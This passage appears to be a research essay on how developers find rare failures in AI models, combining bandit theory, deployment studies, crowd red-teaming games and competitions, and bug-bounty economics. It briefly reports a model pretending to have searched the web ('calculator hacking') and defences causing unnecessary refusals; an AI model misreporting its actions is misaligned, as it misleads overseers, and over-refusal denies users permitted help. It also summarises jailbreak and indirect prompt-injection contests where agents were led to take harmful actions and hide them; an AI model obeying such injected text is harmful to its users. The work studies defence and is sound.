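A model that usually answers a request safely can still, on rare occasions, give a harmful answer to the same request. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Nobody would type the same request 10,000 times, but 10,000 people who each send it once carry out the same test. A developer can also automate the test, so paid testers and ordinary users are not the only options.

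Automated tests on a sample of real conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such test, which could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Among 1.2 billion conversations a week, users would run into it about 120 times, and the developer might not find out.

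Best-arm theory is about finding the arm with the highest average reward, whereas the developer wants to find rare failures. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries can lower an arm's average by at most 0.0001. To rank arms that closely under Shi and colleagues' bound, even with its constants set to one, the principal would need about 285 million pulls from each agent. Seeing the failure once is much easier, taking 30,000 pulls in total, provided that somebody makes the right tries. A principal who only wants the best arm may also stop collecting data on an arm long before its rare failure appears.

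*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) studies a searcher whose aim is closer to the developer's. The searcher requests items from several sources and wants to find as many different interesting ones as possible. At each step, the searcher estimates how likely each source is to produce a new interesting item, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the source with the highest total. The estimate is the number of interesting items seen exactly once, divided by the number of tries. The follow-up, *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), traces this estimate to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

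Suppose office workers have made 10,000 tries and found five failures that have each appeared only once. The estimated chance that their next try reveals a new failure is 0.05%. If nurses have made 200 tries and found four such failures, the estimate for them is 2%. A developer with money for more testing should probably spend it on nurses. *STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to software testing, including estimating the remaining risk when testers have found no failures. 30,000 clean tries are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. However, these estimates hold only if future tries have the same mix as past ones, and they give trivial and catastrophic failures equal weight.

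Ordinary use can show how common a failure is, while a bounty report shows only that it is possible. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a search aimed at failures shows where a model fails but not how often it would fail on a given mix of requests. To estimate that rate, the developer needs a record of requests that nobody chose for their chance of failing.

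### Three illustrations

With a large crowd and 100,000 rounds, Shi and colleagues' bound on payments falls to zero if an arm's local gap is no more than about 2.8 times its global gap. Applied literally to dangerous requests, this condition gives an absurd result. Suppose the answer to such a request is worth nothing to honest users, while their best use of the model is worth 0.7. Both gaps are then 0.7, so their ratio is 1 and the principal pays nothing, but it learns only that the dangerous request is not the users' favourite, which it could have guessed.

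Replacing the global gap with the difference the developer needs to detect makes the test more useful. That difference is how far the failure rate exceeds what the developer would tolerate. This adaptation is not part of the theorem. The three cases below are only illustrations and use invented numbers.

| Case | User's loss per try | Excess failure rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday error: wrong totals in expense reports | 0.10 | 0.10 (15% against a tolerated 5%) | 1 |
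| Rule that people enjoy testing: enthusiasts | 0 | 0.20 (25% against 5%) | 0 |
| The same rule: everyone else | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Dangerous help: honest users | 0.70 | 0.0001 (one in 10,000 against none) | 7,000 |

Users who want their expenses added up lose a little by asking the model instead of using a spreadsheet, and they run into the error during their own work. Twenty requests give a 96% chance of seeing it, so a bounty for this failure would pay people to find what users would find anyway.

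For example, a developer might forbid the model to give away the endings of films. Most people would rather spend their time on something other than testing that rule, but enthusiasts lose nothing by trying. Since the model behaves the same way for everyone, the enthusiasts' attempts may be all the developer needs to test the rule.

Dangerous help misses the threshold by a factor of about 2,500, although this alone doesn't prove that payment is necessary. Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that users' own learning is enough either, since only the enthusiasts would pass with the proof's full constants. The more basic problem is that honest users supply no suitable tries, because they already know the answer would be useless to them and have nothing to learn by asking. The rough count for UCB has each of them making about 44 such requests, but it assumes an agent that starts out not knowing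 what an arm is worth to it. The 30,000 tries must therefore come from people with some other reason to make them, such as pay.

### People who want the harmful answer

Some users have a use for dangerous help. In the theory, they are ideal agents because requesting that help is their favourite arm, so they explore it without a bonus and may continue for a long time.

Suppose 100 such people make 300 tries each, or 30,000 in total. There is a 95% chance that at least one try succeeds, and on average about three do. If the developer sees every try, it learns as much as it would from paid testers, but only after about three dangerous answers have reached people who meant to use them. At $5 a try, the same search by paid testers would cost $150,000. That is worth paying if it lets the developer fix the problem before these users find it, and if the three successes would have done more than $150,000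 in damage.

The failed attempts are harmless and useful, because they show the developer what people want from the AI model. But the people making them have good reason to disguise what they want and no reason to report a success. Agents in the free-pull model gain nothing by hiding their results, so the principal can trust what it sees. A developer that trusted what it saw from users would underestimate the danger.

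People who break a model's rules for fun are often much less secretive. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who became interested in red-teaming after seeing Reddit users post their ChatGPT conversations, and another who studied an online community where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Free results are therefore easiest to get for rules that people break for fun, and hardest to get from people who plan to use what they find.

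Harmful users are also a poor source of varied failures. Once they find an attack that works, they gain most by repeating it, as any good learner would. The developer then sees the same failure many times, and these users explore again only when the attack stops working.

### When the model changes

The basic theory assumes that an arm's average reward never changes, but rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models change over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical category, these changes were larger than those from one release to the next, but the largest changes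 came with new releases. Updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of the changes within a release.

Old results therefore lose some but not all of their value. Williams and colleagues tested a more elaborate method for forecasting GPT-5.4's rates, but overall it did not beat simply reusing the GPT-5.2 rates. Reusing the old rates did worse where rates had changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. A new release can also bring a failure that no earlier result could have measured. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

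Requests made to one version of a model can still be used to test the next, even after the original results are out of date. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. An automated check of these new answers would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. Users' free tries on one version can thus become free tests of the next, which favours relying on users. However, the method is not yet dependable: it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. A developer also cannot replay a request that nobody has made. If 30,000 paid tries have shown that a dangerous failure is rare in one version, the developer has to run those tries again on the next, although it may be able to automate them.

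Payments also grow faster when rewards change. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, study a principal who pays myopic agents while the arms' average rewards jump at unknown times. When the averages are fixed, total payments can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. With jumps, their best bound grows like T^(1/4) and like the number of jumps to the power 7/4, so going from one jump to ten multiplies it by about 56. The method behind this bound uses only recent results. Sudden changes are also a problem for persuasion, because Ramalingam and colleagues' guarantee requires users to believe that average rewards change slowly.

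Agents who explore on their own may start exploring again when the model changes. By the rough count for UCB, an agent pulls an arm with a local gap of 0.2 about 576 times in 100,000 rounds. If an update every 10,000 rounds made the agent start over, it would pull that arm about 460 times between updates, or 4,600 times in all. A model with occasional updates that users notice could therefore get much more free exploration than one that never changed.

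Frequent updates have the opposite effect. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins that pay $1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and before each new toss there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with another coin of the same sort. One toss reveals which kind the second coin is, but that knowledge is almost always out of date by the next toss. The best plan is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents a toss on average. Thompson sampling explores as if the knowledge would last, and earns at most 75 cents on average.

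The same reasoning applies to people. In an earlier example, a user whose familiar method worked 60% of the time needed at least four choices remaining for a new method to be worth trying. If the new method changed completely after every three uses, that user would never try it. The value of experimenting therefore depends on how often someone does a particular task between updates. With four releases in about seven months, a person who writes letters every day has plenty of time to benefit from experiments, but a person who fills in one tax form a year uses a different model each time and has little more reason to explore than a myopic agent.

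### When users stop exploring

The free-pull theorem requires agents who never completely stop exploring, but people often stop when something works well enough. If someone's usual way of getting a summary works 95% of the time, even a perfect alternative would add only five good summaries per hundred, and finding it takes effort. As models improve, users will probably search less for better ways to do familiar tasks. They may still try the model on new tasks, so more of their free pulls would come from new kinds of request and fewer from repeated comparisons of old ones.

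The theorem's time scale is also unrealistic for a person. It guarantees that UCB agents make a minimum number of free pulls only if the horizon is long enough. With three arms, α = 2 and a smallest local gap of 0.2, Shi and colleagues' condition requires about 300,000 rounds, which would take 41 years at 20 requests a day. Real users may explore sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

A developer could hardly enforce the rule that an agent who refuses one bonus never gets another offer, since most people who see a bounty announcement ignore it and anyone excluded could open a new account. This matters less than it might seem, because Shi and colleagues adopted the rule mainly to make the proof rigorous. In a further simulation with the two agents of opposite tastes, they let the agents refuse a fifth of all offers at random and never banned them. The principal still found the best arm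 every time and spent slightly less.

Random refusals are easier to deal with than calculated ones. A tester might keep quiet about a failure in the hope of a larger bounty later. If the programme pays only the first person to report a failure, a rival may report it first. An update may also remove the failure before anyone is paid. Both risks discourage waiting, so competition among testers can partly replace the ban in the proof.

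A developer may be less able to wait than the theory's principal, who cares only about having the right answer at the end and watches for half the horizon before paying anyone. A few months of watching may be acceptable when the failure is a wrong total in an expense report, but if the AI gives dangerous help, somebody may find and use that failure in the meantime. A developer could therefore offer bounties for dangerous failures from the first day and wait to see what users find before paying for anything else. Shi and colleagues also note that the watching phase can be much shorter, for example √T rounds, which is 316 when T is 100,000. By the rough count, this still yields about half as many free pulls as watching for 50,000 rounds.

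## What have unpaid and prize-seeking crowds found in AI models?

Crowds of outsiders have made millions of attempts to break AI models, mostly without pay for their time. Some were playing a game, some joined a public exercise, and some hoped to win a prize. These attempts provide figures for how much searching people will do unpaid, how they divide it among themselves, and whether they keep going when they fail. They aren't a direct test of the free-pull theorem, because people trying to break a model differ from users who have work to do.

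### Games, free platforms and public exercises

The largest of these crowds plays Gandalf, an online game from the AI security company Lakera. Each level is a chatbot that knows a secret password and has some defence against revealing it. A player who extracts the password enters it to reach a harder level. The right password proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge whether it did. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people have played since May 2023 and sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

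Players have together spent more than 25 years on the game, or about 219,000 hours. At the $50 an hour used in earlier examples, that time would have cost about $11 million. However, each player spent only about 13 minutes on average, all of it trying to get chatbots to reveal a made-up password.

In October and November 2024, Lakera ran a controlled version of the game, in which 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. Lakera randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot. With the open-ended chatbot, 89% of players passed the undefended first level and 62% passed the second, which had a weak defence. 24% passed all three middle levels, and 0.7% passed the last level, which combined several defences.

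*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players both attack and defend. Each player writes instructions for a language model that guards their account of in-game money. Other players try to get past the model, and an attack succeeds only if it replies "access granted". The designers chose this simple test so that nobody would have to decide whether a model had broken a complicated rule. A successful attacker takes part of the victim's balance, but players cannot win real money.

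Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's full record from June 2023 to February 2024. In that time, 3,244 players made 415,644 attacks on one another, and about 33,000 (7.9%) succeeded.

Most of those successes would help a model's developer little, since many only show that some player wrote a careless defence. Toyer and colleagues filtered the first 126,808 attacks for ones that might work more widely. They paired these at random with well-made defences, kept the pairs in which the attack fooled at least two of three models, and removed unsuitable cases by hand, which left 1,344 test cases.

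Crucible, a free platform from the security company Dreadnode, offers puzzles for people who want to practise attacking AI models. Solving one yields a digital token that the platform can check. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 of these puzzles over 400 days, and 4,214 attempts succeeded. Crucible also hosted official competitions, so some users may have had more to gain than the satisfaction of solving a puzzle.

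In public exercises, participants look for a wider range of failures than in the games. In the US exercise described earlier, 457 participants attacked three models, trying to produce as many rule violations as they could. Kennedy and colleagues give no totals for attempts or violations, so the exercise's yield can't be compared with that of the games. As a non-cash incentive, the organisers chose the testers for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. They also ran an exercise with a Singapore government agency on cultural and linguistic bias, covering nine countries and languages. Recognising such bias takes local knowledge, which doesn't help in a password game.

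### Competitions with prizes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, trying, for example, to make them leak private data or take forbidden actions. An AI judge assessed each submission, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes were available to decide appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They eventually broke every model on every kind of behaviour tested. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

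*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants could write only one piece of outside material that an AI agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from its user. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

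Gray Swan has since turned this into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public challenge, with large prizes, that targets agents as companies deploy them.

| Crowd | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf trial | 15,448 | 279,675 | 18 | 0.7% to 89% of players, depending on level | None |
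| Tensor Trust | 3,244 | 415,644 | 128 | about 33,000 (7.9%) | In-game money |
| Crucible | 1,674 | 214,271 | 128 | 4,214 (2.0%) | None on the platform itself |
| US public exercise | 457 | not reported | not reported | not reported | Chance of a place at a later event |
| 2025 agent challenge | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | over 62,000 (3.4%) | $171,800 |
| Late 2025 competition | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 (3.2%) | $40,000 |

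### What the prize money bought

On average, people in the prize competitions made several times as many attempts as people on Tensor Trust or Crucible, and in weeks instead of months. The prizes may explain part of this difference, but keen attackers are more likely to enter a competition, and a closing date gives entrants a reason to hurry.

Even so, the prizes covered only a small part of the cost of the searching. They came to about 10 cents per attempt in the agent challenge and 15 cents in the later competition. If an attempt takes a minute, then at $50 an hour it uses 83 cents' worth of somebody's time, so the prizes paid for between 11% and 18% of that time. The rest was a gift to the sponsors, or a gamble on winning. (Attempts made by a script take less time, and the sponsors also had to pay for running the models and judging the results.)

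The prizes also cost little per success, about $2.80 in the first competition and $4.60 in the second, but many successes repeat one another. The second competition's 13 models and 41 scenarios allow at most 533 combinations, so its 8,648 successes average at least 16 per combination. For a developer who only wants to know which models fail in which scenarios, that competition's prizes cost at least $75 per finding.

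Findings also differ greatly in value. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The developer of a well-guarded model would therefore learn much more from a few dozen successful attacks on a robust model than from hundreds on weaker ones.

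Some successes were partly luck, since attacks sometimes failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally beaten. The competition scored each attack on a single run, whereas OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack on a user's agent to work at least half the time. Some of the 8,648 successes would probably not meet that standard.

### A few people do most of the searching

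In the late 2025 competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for the other participants. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If these were largely the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others, and had more successes mainly because they made more attempts.

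Participation in Crucible was just as uneven. Half of its users made 18 attempts or fewer, while the average was 128. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total, and 41% of users never solved a puzzle. Scripts explain some of this inequality. Mulla and colleagues estimate that people used automation in about 5% of cases, counting each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of automated cases and 47.6% of manual ones. Those who wrote scripts may also have been more skilled, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

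Important discoveries can come from very few people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across several scenarios with only small changes of wording, and found five families. Four of the families came from a single participant each, including one that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to what a crowd will find. A developer may need only a few persistent people but can't easily tell in advance who they will be. An open game or competition helps identify them, as the US exercise did when its top scorers became the pool for the next event. Whether these people would continue unpaid matters more to the developer than whether the average participant would.

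### Why people test models

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of unpaid testers' motives. It draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included professors, security testers, an artist, and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that language models might do. Many took ideas from one another's prompts and were careful to give credit. Most of the attacks circulating at the time appeared on public social media, where developers could use them too.

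These motives lead to free exploration for a different reason than the one in the theorem. Curious people, like the enthusiasts in the earlier example, enjoy the attempt itself, whether or not the result improves their later choices. But their curiosity may not last once the novelty wears off, and Gray Swan already has to work hard to keep its community from shrinking.

The interviews also cover an unusual group, because the researchers began with the people who were most active in online discussions and asked them to suggest others. This method misses people who keep their discoveries to themselves, including anyone who planned to use an attack. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to tell them about illegal activity. They didn't set out to measure how common each motive is, and their interviews can't show it.

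Professionals give other reasons. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners who build or reuse collections of test prompts, and some of them wanted to fill technical or regulatory gaps. Many competition entrants probably have mixed motives, since a high place on a leaderboard can bring money, reputation and enjoyment.

### Do testers learn, persist or leave?

Tensor Trust provides some of the clearest evidence that people test models in order to learn. Besides attacking others, players could try a text against their own defence or in a practice area, where there was nothing to steal. They did so 147,705 times, or in 26% of all recorded attempts. Some of these attempts were checks on whether a defence worked, but they also gave players information they could use later. These attempts are the closest match in these records to the theory's free pulls, because players gave up a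 chance of immediate reward and the researchers got the results without paying for them.

Players also learned from attacks made against them. The game showed each player the full text of every attack on their account and whether it had worked. Chen and colleagues compared these texts with similar ones that were circulating at the same time but never reached that player. When an attack beat a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the texts they had not received. Players who were already active attackers did most of the copying, so being attacked seldom turned newcomers into attackers.

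Defenders learned as well. When the owner of a breached account returned within a week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

Once players knew that an attack worked, they used it again. They were about as unlikely to copy a near miss, where the reply only began with the winning words, as a complete failure. By the end, 23.2% of the successful attacks of the most direct kind used texts that players had previously received. The theory predicts that a good learner will behave this way. This can make learners an inefficient source of new findings for researchers, because an attack that spreads through a crowd adds many successes but few new model failures.

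The designers had noticed a similar problem soon after the launch, when players at the top of the leaderboard were reusing their attacks on weakly defended accounts further down. Toyer and colleagues responded by sorting accounts into three ranks and restricting what a player could write when attacking a lower-ranked account, for example by banning vowels. This made reusing attacks less attractive and pushed players towards new ones. A bonus in Shi and colleagues' model has the same purpose, but the restrictions cost the designers no money.

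Unlike UCB agents, players of such games don't always drop the options that fail most often. The hardest puzzle on Crucible had a success rate of 0.03%, yet it drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. A puzzle solver wants one success, which takes about four attempts on the easiest puzzle but more than 3,000 on the hardest. Because puzzle solvers keep trying until they succeed once, they are better suited than ordinary learners to looking for rare model failures. However, a few users with scripts may have made many of those attempts, so the figure doesn't show that most people are so patient.

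Crucible's users showed some persistence when they failed. The typical user who solved a puzzle took 22 minutes from first attempt to success, while the typical user who didn't solve it spent 42 minutes. On Gandalf, the few players who beat the last level with the open-ended chatbot needed an average of 42 prompts when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 87 when it ran on GPT-4, compared with one or two at the first level.

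Most Gandalf players had left long before that. Some had switched to the ordinary version of the game, which they could do at any time, so the trial can't show how many people gave up altogether. It also can't easily show whether people improve, because players reach a later level only by passing the earlier ones. Those who remain are therefore better on average than those who started, even if nobody has learned anything.

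The late 2025 competition is no more conclusive. For each model, the success rate stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated. Contestants may not have improved, or they may have improved while the easier targets ran out. For a few models, successes came faster for a while, possibly because someone was reusing a strong attack. A steady success rate therefore doesn't show that contestants kept finding new kinds of failure.

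### Would ordinary use reveal the same failures?

The Gandalf researchers also ran a test relevant to whether ordinary users can replace deliberate attackers. They sent the game's open-ended chatbot 1,000 ordinary requests from an existing collection of conversations, plus 60 harmless ones written to resemble attacks, such as a question about how ciphers work. They did this with each of the three models at each level of defence.

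At the undefended first level, GPT-3.5 revealed the password in response to 3.9% of these requests and GPT-4 in response to 1.1%, so an ordinary user would soon have noticed the problem. With even the weakest defence in place, none of the three models openly revealed the password in response to a harmless request. But players trying to get the password beat that defence in 62% to 80% of sessions, depending on the model, and needed only four to seven prompts on average when they succeeded.

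So a failure that attackers can find in a few minutes may not appear in a thousand ordinary requests. This fits the earlier argument that users' own interests limit what they find. But the evidence covers only one kind of failure, and the researchers tested single requests instead of long conversations.

Ordinary requests did reveal that the defences caused unnecessary refusals. With all of them combined, the chatbot wrongly refused 11% of the 1,000 ordinary requests when it ran on GPT-3.5, and about 2% when it ran on either of the other models. Even at 2%, most regular users would run into a refusal within their first hundred requests. Password hunters have no reason to look for unnecessary refusals and might not recognise one, so a developer that relied only on attackers could make its product very secure without noticing that the refusals annoyed customers.

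The same person may do both kinds of testing. Inie and colleagues' interviewees also used language models to learn new subjects, play games and look for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. The researchers found no clear boundary between ordinary and adversarial use, and noted that every interaction adds to a person's experience of how a model behaves. Someone who learns through daily work where a model is unreliable may later be better at attacking it, and the developer won't have paid for that training.

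### Why these comparisons can't show the effect of money

Comparing the unpaid crowds with the prize-seeking ones doesn't isolate the effect of prizes, because the crowds also differed in almost everything else that affects how many failures people find. Tensor Trust players mostly attacked GPT-3.5 through defences written by amateurs, while the competitions used professionally designed scenarios and much newer models. In the late 2025 competition alone, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a wider gap than the one between the crowds in the table.

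The definition of success also varied, and an exact reply, a correct password and a harmful action hidden from the user are not equally hard to get. The choice of denominator also greatly affects the success rate. The report on the 2025 agent challenge gives an overall rate of 12.7%, which is successes divided by user sessions. Dividing by attempts, as in the table, gives 3.4%.

How a red-teaming event is publicized affects who takes part. A free game that spreads on social media attracts people with a few minutes to spare, while a competition announced to security researchers attracts people who already know how to attack a model. If the second group finds more flaws, the prizes may have drawn them in, kept them working, or done neither.

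The instructions alone can change the results. In the simulations mentioned earlier, Feffer and colleagues had a language model rewrite five sets of instructions given to human testers in real exercises, naming different risks more or less precisely. The same model then attacked five target models. Only the instructions varied, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks produced usable results.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad risk, 16.1% when they were somewhat more specific, and 17.3% when they were very specific. Specificity could matter much more for a particular target. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad wording and about 5% with either of the narrower ones. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They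 succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm than when they didn't. These two comparisons are less certain because the examples and definitions were part of the original texts, which also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that, when language models carried out the attacks, changing the risk named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that results from exercises with different instructions are not comparable. Unlike the attacking models, human testers may skim the instructions, interpret them freely or ignore them, so the effect on a real crowd could be larger or smaller.

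Measuring what prizes add would take an experiment that varied only the prizes. This seems feasible, since the Gandalf trial randomly assigned more than 15,000 players to different models and kinds of chatbot. A platform could offer a random half of its players cash for passing a level, while the other half would only advance to the next level. It could then compare how many distinct failures each group found and how long each group's most persistent players kept trying.

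## Do larger rewards bring findings that would otherwise be missed?

Nobody seems to have run a randomized test of prizes for people who attack AI models. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software security. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards it pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its products, after barely changing them since 2013. The highest posted reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares what outsiders found before and after the change. The researchers all have ties to Google, which gave them access to internal records but may also give them a stake in the answer.

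### Google's price rise

The study covers 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. It leaves out bugs tied to grants and special events. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used 367 bugs that 199 people reported to two other Google bounty programmes, whose posted rewards stayed about the same. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools for bug hunting and higher rewards at other companies arrived in 2025, and either could have changed the numbers.

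The programme received 35.4 bugs a month before rewards rose and 48.3 after, an increase of 37%. The comparison programmes grew by 11%. A programme that was already growing would show an increase even if rewards had no effect, so Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the jump between them. Their best estimate was 10 extra bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. The higher rewards may have increased the number of bugs reported, but the study doesn't establish that they did.

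The overall effect looks even less certain without the cloud bugs, because the total then didn't rise at all. Google's cloud products got their own bounty programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted extra reports. But a large grant in December complicates this comparison too, because it drew some of the best researchers away from the remaining products.

The evidence is better for the most sensitive targets, which Google calls Tier 0, where a flaw could have global impact. The monthly number of Tier 0 bugs jumped by 2.3 in July 2024, a statistically significant increase. It also rose when Wang and colleagues left out the cloud products.

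### How strongly findings respond to money

Economists measure the response to larger rewards with the elasticity of supply, which here is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. Doubling the reward brings 20% more findings if the elasticity is 0.2, and twice as many if it is 1.

| Kind of bug | Change in bugs per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity | 95% interval |
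|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 targets | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The two changes for Tier 0 are approximate because they are calculated from other figures in the study. Those figures imply about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the rise and about 20 in the six months after it. With so few bugs, chance can change the elasticity a lot. Two more bugs before the rise would have lowered it from 7.24 to about 5.2.

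The increase may also look larger than it was because of labelling. Google's reward table from before the rise had no column called Tier 0, so reviewers may have sorted some of the earlier bugs by the older categories.

The elasticities also depend on average payments, which can change for reasons other than posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although posted rewards hardly changed, presumably because the mix of bugs changed. Dividing the percentage increase in Tier 0 bugs by the roughly 222% rise in the top posted reward gives an elasticity of about 4. That is still a strong response, but the difference is a reason not to take the figure of 7.24 literally.

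Severity depends on the attack rather than the product it targets, so a severe bug in a minor product isn't Tier 0. Severe bugs also responded weakly to larger rewards, with nearly the same elasticity as bugs in general. A developer therefore can't assume that larger rewards will bring in many more findings just because those findings are serious.

### What an extra finding costs

When elasticity is low, each extra finding is expensive because the higher reward also goes to people who would have reported their bugs for the old one. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 each for 100 findings a month and raises the reward by 1%. Those 100 findings now cost $1,000 more in total. If the elasticity is 0.2, the increase brings in only 0.2 extra findings a month, so each extra finding costs about $6,000, including its own reward. That cost falls to about $1,750 with an elasticity of 1.34 and about $1,150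 with 7.24.

Google's figures show the same effect on a larger scale. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the rise and $202,000 after it. Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each extra bug cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment. So it makes sense to raise rewards only for the kinds of finding that become more frequent when rewards rise, as Google mostly tried to do.

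Many of the extra bugs, however, were not the kinds that the new prices targeted. Wang and colleagues report that rewards for Tier 3 bugs did not rise, yet the published shares imply that these bugs went from about six a month to about ten. Bugs without a tier, which often earned no reward, made up nearly half of the total increase. People may have come for the large rewards and reported whatever they found.

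Tier 2 bugs, by contrast, fell from about ten a month to seven, and from about 29% of the total to 14%. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers moved their effort from these targets to more valuable ones. Researchers may therefore have missed some bugs under the new rewards that they would have found under the old ones.

It is harder to say whether Google would have missed the Tier 0 bugs without the higher rewards. Its own engineers might have found them later, and Wang and colleagues name this as a major open question. Tier 0 bugs and reports of exceptional merit also became less frequent later in 2025, possibly because outsiders had already found many of the bugs within reach. If so, the higher rewards partly brought discoveries forward. An earlier discovery is still valuable if it lets the company fix a flaw before an attacker uses it.

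### Incidental and professional finders

The number of newcomers stayed about the same after rewards rose, but a small group of them found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The newcomers who found the most bugs overall had not moved from Google's other programmes. They may have come from other companies' programmes or worked harder because the pay was better. People who had taken part before July 2024 also found more high-value bugs.

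Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing researchers into two types. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using Google's products for other reasons, or look for them as a hobby. The payment has to be large enough to make them write a report, but paying more than that hardly changes what they do. Professional researchers earn a substantial part of their income from finding bugs, so they search harder, or search elsewhere, when rewards change.

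Incidental researchers who find bugs through ordinary use resemble the agents who make free pulls. In the earlier example, a user who had already found a failure would report it for anything over $100, so raising the bounty from $500 to $1,500 would get nothing more from that user. A professional who still had to search for the failure needed at least $2,100, so raising the bounty from $1,500 to $2,500 could bring a finding that the lower reward would not.

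If this account is right, overall elasticity should be low when users supply many of the findings. But the division into types is an interpretation, because Google's records contain only reports, not how long people spent or what they were doing when they found a bug. Wang and colleagues say that incidental researchers make up most of the participants, but someone who reports one bug could just as well be a professional who searched for weeks and had bad luck. The records also leave out users who noticed a flaw and told nobody, so they can't show how much users discover without being paid.

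### An earlier estimate from HackerOne

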